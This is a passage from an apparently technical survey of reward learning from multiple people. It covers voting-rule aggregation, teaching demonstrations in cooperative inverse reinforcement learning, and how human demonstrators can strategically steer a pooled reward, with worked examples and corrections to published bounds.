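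Other rules are harder to compute. Suppose each person approves of any policy they rank at α or higher. If α is at most 1/e, there is always a policy that everyone approves of. If α is above 7/8, finding the policy with the most approvals is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. It is not known how hard the Borda count is to compute, but a policy that everyone ranks at q or higher always achieves at least a fraction q of the highest possible Borda score.

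In the choice between A and B, a policy is just the probability of picking A, so the rules are easy to compare.

| Rule | How often the robot picks A |
|---|---|
| Pool-first | 100% |
| Raw sum | 0% |
| Sum after scaling ranges to one | 100% |
| Minimum expected reward, each person's worse option at 0 | 75% |
| The same minimum after scaling ranges to one | 50% |
| Nash welfare, each person's worse option as benchmark | 67% |
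| Borda count by volume | 100% |
| Quantile fairness | 50% |
| Proportional veto core | 67% |

Alamdari and colleagues tested their rules on a robot that could monitor one of five warehouses at a time. Each simulated person cared about some of the warehouses and lost reward when an incident occurred at one of them while the robot was elsewhere. The researchers multiplied each person's losses by a random factor, then evaluated the range-scaled returns using the Gini index, where 0 means everyone does equally well, and Nash welfare, here the geometric mean of the returns.

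| Rule | Gini index, 5 people with one warehouse each | Gini index, 10 people with random sets | Nash welfare, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw returns | 0.439 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Minimum of raw returns | 0.286 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.019 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

The raw sum achieved the highest total return by almost ignoring one person. The experimenters drew the reward scales at random and then removed them before judging every rule, so the raw sum and minimum were bound to look bad. The result shows how much damage arbitrary scales can do. It doesn't show that ranks are better than rewards on a sensible scale, because the experimenters did not test a sum or minimum of range-scaled returns.

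Ranking by volume also brings back a version of the scale problem, because the volumes depend on how the designer describes the environment. Suppose the robot has two buttons that both produce A and one that produces B. Nothing has changed for the three people, but K is now a triangle instead of a line segment, and quantile fairness picks A 71% of the time instead of 50%. Like any method based on ranks, it also gives the third person the same influence whether their difference is −6 or −60.

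Alamdari and colleagues assume that inverse reinforcement learning has already recovered each reward accurately, up to scale and a constant. An optimal demonstration reveals less. Ana's trip across the grass fits every grass weight from −1.71 to 0, so it doesn't show whether she would rather wait one step and then cross or set off along the pavement at once. She prefers to wait if her weight is above −0.9. Their method is better suited to the maximum entropy model, where a person's full policy determines the reward up to scale and shaping. Neither scale nor shaping changes how the reward ranks policies in the same environment.

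### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

People who train language models usually fit one reward to comparisons from many annotators. The Borda ranking of such a reward, a result of Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell in *Distributional Preference Learning*, follows from an equation much like the averaging equation for demonstrations. If every pair is equally common in the data, and p(a, b) is the share of comparisons in which a beats b, the fitted reward u satisfies

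Σ_b σ(u(a) − u(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b) for every option a.

The left side is larger for options with a higher fitted reward, and the right side is the Borda count times a constant. The fitted rewards must therefore rank the options in the same order as the Borda count.

If everyone always picks the option they prefer, an option's Borda count is also the share of options that each person ranks below it, averaged over people. Alamdari and colleagues apply the same rule to policies, with K in place of the list of options. So language-model developers who pool comparisons already use a rank-based rule, usually without having chosen it.

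Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count agrees with average utility when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every option. They also give an example where the two disagree, a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, while a minority need the information badly. The Borda count favours leaving the information out, although including it gives higher average utility.

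In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much average utility can be lost by learning from pooled comparisons. They assume utilities between 0 and 1 and people who prefer x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). With one comparison per person, any method can fall short of the best possible average utility by a factor of about β/2 for some populations (about 2.5 at β = 5). The standard method can do worse, by a factor of about β or more.

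With demonstrations, a pooled reward is still the result of a hidden vote, and one choice per person still doesn't reveal how strongly people feel. With two options, a demonstration contains the same information as a comparison. With more options, the voting rule changes. Fickinger and colleagues point out that in a world with a single state, demonstrating amounts to voting for one option. A pooled reward with a separate value for each option then ranks them by their number of votes, which is plurality voting rather than a Borda count. This is why the compromise discussed earlier came first under comparisons but last under demonstrations.

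When there are many states and only a few features, the fit matches average features and need not follow any standard voting rule. If each person votes for an option with probability equal to their utility for it, the expected number of votes equals the total utility, a result by Caragiannis and Procaccia that Gölz and colleagues recall. In the maximum entropy model, these probabilities depend on exponentials of the rewards, so the result does not apply.

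### One reward or several?

The best argument for inferring a single reward is that there may be too little data to infer separate ones. If each person supplies one choice between A and B, the individual estimates are all infinite, and no welfare function can combine them meaningfully. Pooling gives a stable estimate and doesn't require a record of who gave which demonstration. It is also the right approach when people share a reward and their choices differ only by chance.

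One system often has to act for everybody, so it needs a single objective when it acts. Pooling provides one directly, but so does inferring each person's reward first and then combining them. Pooling also still involves an ethical choice about how to weigh people. By Arrow's theorem, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) applies this theorem to reward models fitted to several annotators and concludes that choosing which condition to give up is a design decision that usually remains implicit.

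Designers can make that decision explicitly and still fit one reward. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) constructs training objectives for comparisons that reproduce other voting rules, such as Copeland's, which ranks options by how many rivals they beat in majority votes. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) instead uses the population's average utility as the target for a single reward model and defends that choice with standard axioms for utilitarianism. It acknowledges that the underlying theorem is about lotteries, whereas its own utilities are for definite outcomes.

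Inferring several rewards is worth the extra data when people's aims really differ and the learner can tell them apart. Separate rewards show where people disagree, and they let a community change the welfare function without collecting new demonstrations. They also allow some things to be treated as common and others as personal, as Shah and colleagues do with shared constraints and individual preferences. Separate rewards are easier to update, too. If Ben moves away, an infer-first robot can drop his weight of −3, plan with Ana's −1 and start crossing the grass. A robot with only a pooled reward would have to refit it, and without labels on the trips it could not tell which ones to remove.

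## Why might a person's best demonstration not be the optimal one?

Standard algorithms assume that people demonstrate a task as they would do it with nobody watching. But someone who knows that a robot is learning from them may do better to act differently, even if the robot serves only their interests. An optimal demonstration is the trajectory that has the highest reward for the person, while a best-response demonstration serves them best when they also consider what the robot will infer from it and do later.

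### A game with a shared reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a game between a person and a robot. Both observe the state and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward's parameter θ. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ. Because they share the reward, both benefit when the person teaches and the robot learns, without a separate reward for teaching or learning.

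Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a planning problem for a single agent who cannot see θ. The two players need to remember only the current state and the robot's belief about θ. Such planning problems are still hard to solve. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a repeated version of the game. Their guaranteed reward approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best joint policy's reward. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

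In learning from demonstrations, the person acts first while the robot watches, and then the robot acts alone. When it acts, the robot does best to plan with the average reward under its belief.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. A robot can then make 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. A person who ignores the robot makes one of each only if θ is exactly ½. If the robot expects this behaviour and sees two staples, it estimates θ at ¼ and makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is ½ and makes 50 of each.

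If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so the optimal demonstration is two staples. But the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9, whereas one of each would lead it to make the mixed batch, worth 50. By making one of each, the person loses 0.02 in the demonstration and gains 4.1 from the robot's production. Over both phases, one of each is worth 51, two staples 92(1 − θ) and two paperclips 92θ. One of each is therefore the best response whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92.

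The robot's replies are still best even if it knows the person reasons this way, so neither player has a reason to change. In this example, the average total over all values of θ rises only from 69 to about 69.3, because the demonstration changes only when the person is nearly indifferent.

### A detour that teaches

A detour can teach the robot about something that the optimal path leaves out. For example, a grid has one row of four cells, with a pear tree in the leftmost cell and an apple tree in the rightmost. Nora starts next to the pear tree and has ten moves. Each move that ends at the apple tree is worth 3 to her, and each that ends at the pear tree is worth 2. The robot knows what apples are worth but thinks pears are equally likely to be worth 0 or 2. It applies the maximum entropy model to three possible routes.

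| Nora's demonstration | Her return | Robot's probability that pears are worth 2 | Robot's average value for pears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the apples | 27 | 50% | 0.99 |
| One move to the pears, then to the apples | 23 | 88% | 1.76 |
| To the pears, and stay there | 20 | Over 99% | 2.00 |

Walking straight to the apples is best whether or not Nora likes pears, so the robot learns almost nothing about pears from watching her do it. Suppose the robot starts its own trips at the pear tree and has four moves. Reaching the apples takes three moves, so going there earns 6, and staying is better if pears are worth more than 1.5. The robot leaves for the apples if it saw the straight demonstration, but stays and earns 8 if it saw the detour. The detour loses Nora 4 once and gains 2 on every trip the robot makes, so it gives a higher total from the third trip onwards.

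### Computing an instructive demonstration

On larger problems, comparing every demonstration with its consequences takes too long. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose a shortcut for linear rewards, which chooses the trajectory τ that maximises

w · f(τ) − η ‖f_w − f(τ)‖².

The first term is the person's own return. In the second, f_w is the average feature total that the robot expects from someone with weights w. A robot that matches features will recover something close to w if the demonstration's totals are close to f_w. The number η sets how much return the person will give up to bring the totals closer to f_w, and η = 0 gives the optimal demonstration.

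Ideally, the second term would measure regret, the reward that the robot later loses by acting on its estimate instead of the true weights. Regret takes a lot of computation, and the squared distance is an imperfect substitute. Someone with Nora's weights goes straight to the apples 98% of the time, so the target is 0.03 moves at the pears and 8.96 at the apples. The straight route has the highest return and is also closest to the target, so the squared-distance version never selects the useful detour, whatever η is.

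The instructive demonstration worked much better than the optimal one in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' experiment. A simulated person moved through a grid for the first half of the time, and then the robot took over from a random cell. The reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 smooth bumps at known positions, and the robot used maximum entropy IRL to learn it. The researchers compared the two kinds of demonstration for each of 500 random sets of weights. In the case they illustrate, the optimal demonstration went to the best area and stayed there, while the instructive one visited both areas of high reward.

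The experiment measured the robot's regret, the distance between the true and inferred rewards, and the difference between the trajectory distributions that the two rewards imply. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three (every F statistic exceeded 962, with p < 0.0001), so teaching improved both the robot's policy and the reward it inferred. The advantage in reward distance and trajectory difference was larger with 3 features than with 10.

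The result also depended on how optimal the robot expected the person to be, with regret lowest at an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfect behaviour predicts the same path for many different rewards, so the person cannot show it which reward is right.

### Showing and doing in human experiments

People change their behaviour when they teach. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) predicted these changes with a model in which a teacher imagines an observer who assumes that the teacher is simply doing the task. The teacher chooses a trajectory τ with probability proportional to P(R | τ)^α, where P(R | τ) is the probability this observer would give to the true reward R after seeing τ, and α sets how strongly the teacher favours informative trajectories.

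In one experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, while others, the teachers, earned one based on how well a partner did after watching them. Reaching the goal already reveals it, but the teachers still preferred paths that ruled out the other goals early. For two of the goals, teachers took such paths in an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the other participants.

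The second experiment, with 58 people, used three colours of tile, each of which either was safe or took away 2 points. Teachers walked over a greater variety of safe colours and went back to tiles they had visited an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for people who were just doing the task. Both groups won about the same number of points. A standard maximum likelihood IRL algorithm recovered the true weights better from the teachers' trajectories, although it assumes that people are not teaching. A needless step onto a coloured tile is evidence that the tile is safe, and the algorithm can use that evidence without modelling why the person took the step.

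### What if the robot misreads the demonstrator?

A robot could learn still more if it took into account that the person is teaching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask what happens if the robot is wrong to assume this. Their literal person just does the task, while their pedagogic person chooses demonstrations to inform a robot that expects a literal person. They call a robot literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person it assumes.

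Suppose a robot thinks there is a 1/2 chance that walking on the grass is acceptable. If it is, a literal person chooses grass or pavement with equal probability, while a pedagogic person always chooses grass. After seeing someone on the pavement, a literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, gives a probability of 1/3 that grass is acceptable. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is pedagogic, gives 0. This is a serious error if the person was literal and happened to choose the pavement.

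Write H₀ and H₁ for the literal and pedagogic person, R₀ and R₁ for the corresponding robots, and U for the payoff they share. Milli and Dragan prove that

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to the person it assumes. The middle one holds because the pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal person does. The literal robot therefore has the better worst case. But with people who teach as the model predicts, the pedagogic robot does at least as well as the literal one, so the literal robot isn't the better choice for every population.

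Real teachers may not demonstrate as the pedagogic model predicts. Milli and Dragan applied both robots to data from Ho and colleagues' second experiment. Even when people had been trying to teach, the literal robot inferred the reward slightly more accurately than the pedagogic robot, though the difference was not statistically significant. Only 70% of these people fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. In simulations with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But 90% would still have beaten the literal robot, so people must also depart from the pedagogic model in other ways.

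A model that predicts people better may not help a robot infer their aims better. Milli and Dragan found that a mixture of the two models fitted the teachers much better but did not improve the robot's inferences. They also constructed an example with two possible aims and three possible actions, one of which is ambiguous because it is equally likely under both aims. One model gives every action its true frequency under each aim. The other wrongly makes the ambiguous action twice as likely under the second aim as under the first. The robot still infers the aims better with the inaccurate model. It starts by treating the aims as equally likely, although the second is twice as common in the data, and the model's error happens to compensate for this.

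Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a drawback of the literal assumption. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the robot doesn't know which of two shapes the person wants. The next block must go on the side for the first shape, but can go on the side or on top for the second. If the robot's initial probability for the first shape is b, a block on the side can raise it to at most 2b / (1 + b), however rational the robot assumes the person to be. With b = 0.25, the limit is 0.4, so the robot still builds the second shape. It also builds the second shape if the person places the block on top, so the person can't get the first shape with either move.

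A pedagogic robot would instead assume that a person who places a block on the side is deliberately signalling the first shape, because someone who wanted the second could have avoided confusion by building upwards. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this gives people more control even when the robot's model of them is inaccurate. But a literal person who wants the second shape places the block on the side half the time, and the robot would then infer the wrong shape, so the extra control is useful only to someone who knows how the robot will interpret each move.

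### What a teacher must know about the learner

A demonstration can be informative without giving up reward. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the teacher choose where each demonstration starts but keep every action optimal. In their six-cell grid, a path from one corner shows that the person avoids a grey cell, while a path from another start leaves open whether grey and white cells are equally good. Each optimal action gives the learner a set of linear inequalities on the weights. Teaching with the fewest demonstrations means finding the smallest set of demonstrations that covers all the inequalities implied by the full policy. Brown and Niekum's algorithm searches for this set greedily, each time adding the demonstration that covers the most missing inequalities.

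A teacher who knows which features the learner can perceive may do better by demonstrating a suboptimal policy. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, describe a row of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and a learner that perceives only whether it is in the middle cell. The optimal policy goes right and alternates between the last two cells, for a long-run average of 0.75 per step. To this learner, going left and alternating between the first two cells looks the same, but it averages −0.75. If the teacher instead alternates between the middle and fourth cells, the demonstration averages only 0.25, but the learner's worst imitation averages −0.25 instead of −0.75. Haug and colleagues bound the possible loss by what they call teaching risk, which measures how much of the true weight vector the learner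 cannot perceive.

The learner may also be unwilling to copy the teacher. In *Learner-aware Teaching*, Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues study a grid where stars are worth 1 and pluses 0.9, but one learner avoids certain objects near the stars. After watching optimal demonstrations, which lead to the stars, this learner earned an average reward of 0.01. It earned 7.20 when the teacher took its aversion into account, compared with 8.00 for a learner without aversions.

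Finally, it helps to know the learner's current estimate of the reward. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze et al., 2019) considers a teacher who knows the learner's weights and how each demonstration will change them. If suitable demonstrations are available and the learner can represent a good enough reward, the number of demonstrations needed grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable loss in return. A second teacher knows none of this, but tests the learner from time to time and demonstrates the task on which their returns differ most. In a driving simulator, this teacher was almost as effective as the first. But when the learner's linear reward could not express that a carpool lane is good unless police are present, the second teacher kept repeating that lesson without progress.

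### Several teachers with one reward

Each of these studies has a single teacher, so applying their results to a pool of people is an inference. If people share a reward, their best responses may be complementary, with each person demonstrating something different. For example, suppose there is a plum tree one step above Nora's starting cell, also worth 2 per move. 100 people with Nora's values make one trip each, and each chooses whether to walk straight to the apples or detour to the pears or the plums first. The robot fixes the value of apples at 3 and fits the values of pears and plums by maximum entropy IRL.

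| Straight | Past the pears | Past the plums | Recovered value of pears | Recovered value of plums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | No lower limit | No lower limit |
| 98 | 2 | 0 | 2.11 | No lower limit |
| 96 | 2 | 2 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| 80 | 10 | 10 | 3.92 | 3.92 |

The robot cannot learn from a hundred optimal demonstrations that pears or plums have any value, but it can recover both values almost correctly from four detours, even without labels showing who made them. A pool has an advantage over a single teacher because the average of many trajectories can closely match the average features that the robot expects, which one trajectory can only approximate.

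In the last row, too many people teach, so the robot treats each detour as ordinary behaviour and concludes that pears and plums are both worth more than apples. Each person's best response therefore depends on how many others are already making detours, even when no one's rewards conflict. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open how one person and one robot would arrive at matching strategies, and a group of teachers would also have to coordinate with each other.

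## How can one demonstrator steer the pooled reward, and what removes the incentive?

When people want different things from a robot, a demonstration that serves one of them can harm the others. Fickinger and colleagues studied this conflict in two papers from July and December 2020. In their setting, a robot fits a single maximum entropy reward to several people's pooled demonstrations. They asked which trajectory a person should demonstrate to make the robot act in their interest.

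### The best response to an average

The fitted reward depends on the trajectories only through their average features, so a person can steer the reward by steering the average. Let μᵢ be the feature totals that fit person i's own reward. The pool's average equals μᵢ when

(f(τᵢ) + Σ_{j≠i} f(τⱼ)) / N = μᵢ,

and solving for person i's own trajectory gives

f(τᵢ) = Nμᵢ − Σ_{j≠i} f(τⱼ).

The right side is μᵢ if there is only one demonstrator. If there are more, the person has to overshoot the target by the sum of everyone else's shortfalls.

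For example, Kira and Leo each take a walk of eight steps, and the only feature is the number of steps in the shade, from 0 to 8. Kira's target is 2 and Leo's is 6. If Kira shows 2, Leo would ideally show 2 × 6 − 2 = 10, but he can't show more than 8.

| Who is strategic | Kira shows | Leo shows | Average | Recovered weight on shade | Robot's steps in the shade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 | Any number |
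| Leo | 2 | 8 | 5 | +0.51 | 8 |
| Kira | 0 | 6 | 3 | −0.51 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | Any number |

The last two columns assume that a walker can choose sun or shade freely at each step. Under the maximum entropy model, the expected number of shaded steps is then 8σ(w) for a weight of w, so Kira's own weight is −1.10 and Leo's is +1.10. Leo's exaggeration moves the average by only one step, but a robot that plans with the recovered reward goes from having no preference to walking entirely in the shade, which is the best outcome for Leo and the worst for Kira.

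When both are strategic, the average returns to 4 and the robot behaves as if both had been honest. But a learner that kept their walks separate would wrongly infer from this data that Kira never tolerates shade and Leo never tolerates sun.

Leo's best response depends on how many shaded steps Kira shows. If she showed 5, he would do best with 7. But he doesn't need to know her exact number, because 8 is his best response whenever she shows 4 or fewer.

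With more people, strategic behaviour can also change the average. Suppose five people have targets of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7, and each wants the average as close as possible to their own target. Honest walks average 3.8. If everyone is strategic, the three with the lowest targets show 0 and the other two show 8, for an average of 3.2, and nobody can bring the average closer to their target by changing only their own walk. In this kind of game, the strategic average is always the median of the N people's targets together with N − 1 fixed values, which are 1.6, 3.2, 4.8 and 6.4 in this example.

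One person has little influence on the average of a large pool. If 100 others all show 2 shaded steps, Leo can raise the average only from 2.04 to 2.06 by exaggerating. This matters only if the recovered weight is already close to the point where the robot would change its route. Leo has more influence if he supplies more trajectories. If he supplies three walks and Kira supplies one, he can bring the average to exactly 6 by showing 8, 7 and 7 shaded steps.

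### How hard is the best response to compute?

Larger environments have too many trajectories to check one by one, so Fickinger and colleagues instead search over occupancy measures, with one unknown for each combination of state, action and time step. A grid of 30 cells with four actions and 40 steps, for example, has 4,800 unknowns. The search minimises the squared distance between the demonstration's feature totals and Nμᵢ − Σ f(τⱼ). Because the balance equations for occupancy measures are linear, this is a convex quadratic problem, which standard solvers can solve in polynomial time.

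Some voting rules are hard to manipulate because calculating how to do it would take too long. In their December paper, Fickinger and colleagues conclude that computation does not prevent manipulation here, since their solver found best responses very quickly.

However, the solver works on a simplified problem. The person wants a high return from the robot's behaviour, and a feature average close to their target may not produce the highest return available. The solver may also return a randomised policy, while the person has to supply a single trajectory, and finding the trajectory closest to a target can be much harder. For example, if each step offers a choice between collecting a given number and collecting nothing, hitting a target total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. The claim that people can compute a best-response trajectory in polynomial time therefore holds only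 for the simplified problem. The hardness of the exact problem gives the learner little protection, because someone who wants to steer the reward can usually manage with an approximate answer.

### The gridworld test

The July paper tests the solver in a 5 by 6 grid with three features and a horizon of 40 steps. The solver chooses the second person's trajectory based on both the reward that person earns while demonstrating and the distance from the feature target. The second person's weights are (0.9, 1, 0).

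When the first person's weights are (1, 0, 0), the second person does best by demonstrating the optimal trajectory. When the first person's weights are (0, 0, 1), the solver finds a different trajectory that serves the second person better. Suppose each feature marks a different kind of cell. If the robot adopts the first person's preference for feature 1, the second person still gets a reward of 0.9 per step, so they can gain at most 4 over 40 steps by steering it elsewhere. If the robot pursues feature 3, the second person gets no reward and could gain up to 40 by steering it elsewhere.

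In the second case, the changed trajectory pulls the pooled average towards the second person's target. This changes the recovered reward, so the robot plans a different route. The December paper has a similar test, in which the first person is always honest. The two people's total return from the robot's route was significantly higher when the second person was honest too, so when the second person steered, the first lost more than the second gained.

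One such case proves that maximum entropy IRL on pooled demonstrations is not a straightforward mechanism (a procedure in which every participant has a strategy that is best whatever the others do). But a test with two simulated people cannot show how often a demonstrator would benefit from steering the reward.

### What Gibbard's theorems rule out

Allan Gibbard proved two theorems that limit how much a better algorithm could help. The first, from 1973, covers procedures that don't use chance. If at least three outcomes are possible and people may rank them in any order, the only straightforward procedure is a dictatorship, in which one person's choice decides the outcome. The second, from 1978, allows chance and shows that a straightforward procedure must be a lottery over two kinds of rule, leaving aside strategies that are best only for exceptional preferences. One kind lets a single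 person choose from a fixed menu, and the other always picks between the same two outcomes.

Fickinger and colleagues apply these theorems by treating demonstrations as votes and the robot's trajectory as the outcome. This works if people care only about what the robot does, or if their preferences about the demonstration itself hardly affect what they demonstrate.

Under the uniform mixture, which follows one demonstrator at random, everybody does best by showing what they want the robot to do. This is one of the lotteries that Gibbard's second theorem allows, but it never picks a compromise that is nobody's favorite. Suppose Kira values three plans at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Leo values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The robot picks the first or third plan, each with a combined value of 0.6, although the second has a combined value of 0.8.

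Gibbard's condition that people may rank the outcomes in any order often fails when rewards add up over steps. Suppose three walkers pass two ponds, and each gets a reward at each pond that depends on the side taken there. If a robot follows the majority at each pond, each walker does best to show the side they prefer at each one, whatever the others do. The procedure is therefore straightforward, even though it has four possible routes, no dictator and no randomness. It works because additive rewards rule out some preferences, such as wanting to go left at the second pond only after going left at the first.

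Fickinger and colleagues state the impossibility result too broadly, for every finite environment. It does hold for a single choice among three or more options that people can rank in any order. So no method can be straightforward in every environment unless it is one of the lotteries Gibbard describes.

### Making the demonstration costly to distort

The main proposal in the December paper is to collect demonstrations that matter to the people giving them. Someone who is doing real work loses something by doing it badly. Person i then chooses a trajectory to maximise

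β Rᵢ(τᵢ) + E[Rᵢ(robot's trajectory)],

where β sets how much they care about their own demonstration compared with the robot's behaviour. Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism collegial when it uses this cost to keep people honest. They claim that if every reward is a whole number from 0 to M, every mechanism is straightforward once β > M.

They print no proof, but the natural argument compares the cost of a distorted demonstration with its possible gain. Let Δ be the gap between the person's best return from demonstrating and the next-highest return. Let G be the most that their choice of demonstration can change their return from the robot. A suboptimal demonstration costs at least βΔ and gains at most G, so nobody benefits from one if

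βΔ > G.

If rewards are whole numbers and the environment is deterministic, Δ is at least 1. But a robot that acts for T steps can earn the person a total reward anywhere from 0 to MT, so the argument requires β > MT rather than the published bound, which leaves out the horizon T.

A small example shows that the horizon is needed. At each of ten steps, Kira and Leo can press a button or not, and each press is worth 1 to the person who makes it. The robot's presses are also worth 1 each to Leo. The robot presses ten times if Leo skipped exactly one step and Kira skipped it too. Otherwise it never presses. Here M is 1. If β is 2, pressing at every step gives Leo 2 × 10 = 20, while skipping the same step as Kira gives him 2 × 9 + 10 = 28. Leo should skip the first step if Kira skips it, but the second if she skips that one, so no strategy is best in both cases, even though β is greater than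 M. The robot's rule is strange, but the example is valid because the proposition covers every mechanism.

For rewards that are not whole numbers, the paper requires β > M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between a person's highest reward for a single step and any lower one. Here too, the relevant gap is between the total rewards of whole trajectories. If one path earns 1 and then 0, and another earns 0.5 and then 0.49, γ is 0.5 but the totals differ by only 0.01. It would therefore take a β of 100 to deter someone who could gain 1 by showing the worse path.

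Even with a very large β, a demonstrator has no strategy that is best in every case when two demonstrations are equally good. Someone who likes options A and B equally loses nothing by demonstrating either, and which one helps more may depend on what the others show. Such a person still never has a reason to show a suboptimal trajectory. Random environments are another problem, because the expected returns of two policies can differ by much less than 1 even when all rewards are whole numbers.

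The main practical difficulty is that β, the weight on the demonstrations, is usually small. In the July paper, β grows with the number of demonstrations a person gives and falls with the number of times the robot acts. If someone gives 10 demonstrations and the robot then makes 1,000 deliveries, β is about 0.01.

Earlier, Ben considered walking round a small patch of grass to keep a delivery robot off the large lawns. Suppose each such walk lowers his reward by 0.2, and each robot trip across a lawn lowers it by 1.161. If his walks determine what the robot does, honesty would become the better choice only once he had to make about six of these walks for every robot trip.

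In the December gridworld, the second person became honest when β exceeded about 100. The solver weighs the person's return against a squared distance between feature totals rather than against the return from the robot, so this threshold depends on the units of the features and is hard to compare with the theoretical bounds.

### Voting by demonstrating

A loss too small to guarantee honesty can still make steering less common. Fickinger and colleagues show this for three voters who choose among three options by plurality, with ties broken at random. Each voter's values for the options add up to 1. An ordinary voter gets value only from the outcome, while one who votes by demonstrating also receives β times the value of the option they pick.

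Suppose a voter values the options at a > b > c. An insincere vote can help only when the other two voters split between the voter's second and third choices. A sincere vote then creates a three-way tie, worth (a + b + c) / 3 = 1/3 on average, while a vote for the second choice makes it win, worth b. Without demonstration rewards, the insincere vote is better when b > 1/3. With them, it is better when

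(β + 1)b > βa + 1/3.

In ordinary voting, an insincere vote benefits someone with values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 because 0.4 is more than 1/3. With β = 1, an insincere vote yields 0.8 and a sincere vote yields 0.83, so this person does better by voting sincerely. Someone with values of 0.5, 0.48 and 0.02 still does better by voting insincerely.

If all sets of values are equally likely, the fraction of cases in which a voter could gain by voting insincerely is 1 / (3(1 + 2β)).

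| Weight on the demonstration, β | Share of value profiles open to manipulation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/9 |
| 10 | 1/63 |

The first two rows match the December paper. The July paper gives 1/9 as the share that is manipulable in ordinary voting but not in voting by demonstrating. This should be 2/9, the difference between 1/3 and 1/9. The share never reaches zero, because there are always voters who value their top two options almost equally.

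These shares count the values for which an insincere vote could ever help, so actual opportunities are rarer. If the other two voters choose at random, they split between a voter's second and third choices only 2/9 of the time, and that voter would have to know or guess that they had split this way.

### The bandit apprentice game

The July paper extends this idea to repeated choices. In the bandit apprentice game, several people take turns pulling the arms of a multi-armed bandit, and then the robot takes over. Each person knows what every arm is worth to them. The robot sees which arm each person pulls, but not the reward. Its goal is to pull the arm with the highest average value across people.

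This is hard even if everyone is honest. With one person who always pulls their best arm, the robot learns from a single pull which arm to choose. With two people like Kira and Leo, who each have a favourite and share a second choice, the robot sees only the two favourites. It has no evidence that the compromise exists, and it loses 0.1 per pull on average for as long as it runs. Fickinger and colleagues state as theorems that regret is zero with one person and, in the worst case, grows in proportion to time with several.

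They then consider strategic people who each make T pulls before the robot makes one. Let R* be the value of a person's best arm and Δ its lead over the next best. If

T > R* / ((1 − γ)Δ),

any strategy that picks a best arm less than a share γ of the time is worse than an honest one. With R* = 0.5, Δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this requires more than 50 pulls. More than 10% of those pulls would then be dishonest, at a cost of more than 0.5, which is the most the robot's single pull could be worth. This reasoning assumes that people's pulls don't influence what the other people do later.

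The theorem does not rule out occasional dishonesty. One false pull loses the person 0.1 but could gain them 0.5 if the robot reacted strongly to it. Plurality voting with shared control removes this incentive by counting only the arm that each person pulls most often. To change that arm, someone must pull other arms at least half the time. Fickinger and colleagues show that, for people without tied best arms, honesty is then best if the number of pulls each person makes, T, is greater than 2C/ε. Here C is an upper limit on the value of anyone's best arm, and ε is a lower limit on its lead over the next best. With C = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, more than 10 pulls each are enough.

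If the robot later made 1,000 pulls instead of one, each person would have to make more than 10,000. The rule also requires each pull to be labeled with the person who made it, so it cannot work with pooled demonstrations.

Plurality voting misses compromises even when people vote honestly, so Fickinger and colleagues designed a second mechanism that reveals each person's full ranking. Each person receives an arm's reward only the first time they pick it, so people who prefer rewards sooner pick the arms in order from best to worst. The robot gives an arm 1 point for coming first in someone's order, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. It then chooses an arm at random half the time, and otherwise draws one with probability proportional to its points.

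Honest ordering is best because each person gives out a fixed total number of points, so they should give the most to the arm they like best. This is consistent with Gibbard's second theorem, since the point system is equivalent to drawing a person and a rank at random and choosing the arm that person put at that rank.

For M arms, the best arm's total value is at most on the order of √(M log M) times the expected total value of the mechanism's choice. If the robot chose at random, this ratio could be as high as M. This worst-case guarantee does not ensure a good result in every problem. For Kira and Leo's three options, the mechanism picks the compromise only 30% of the time, slightly less often than a random choice would.

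### Strategy-proof learning from comparisons

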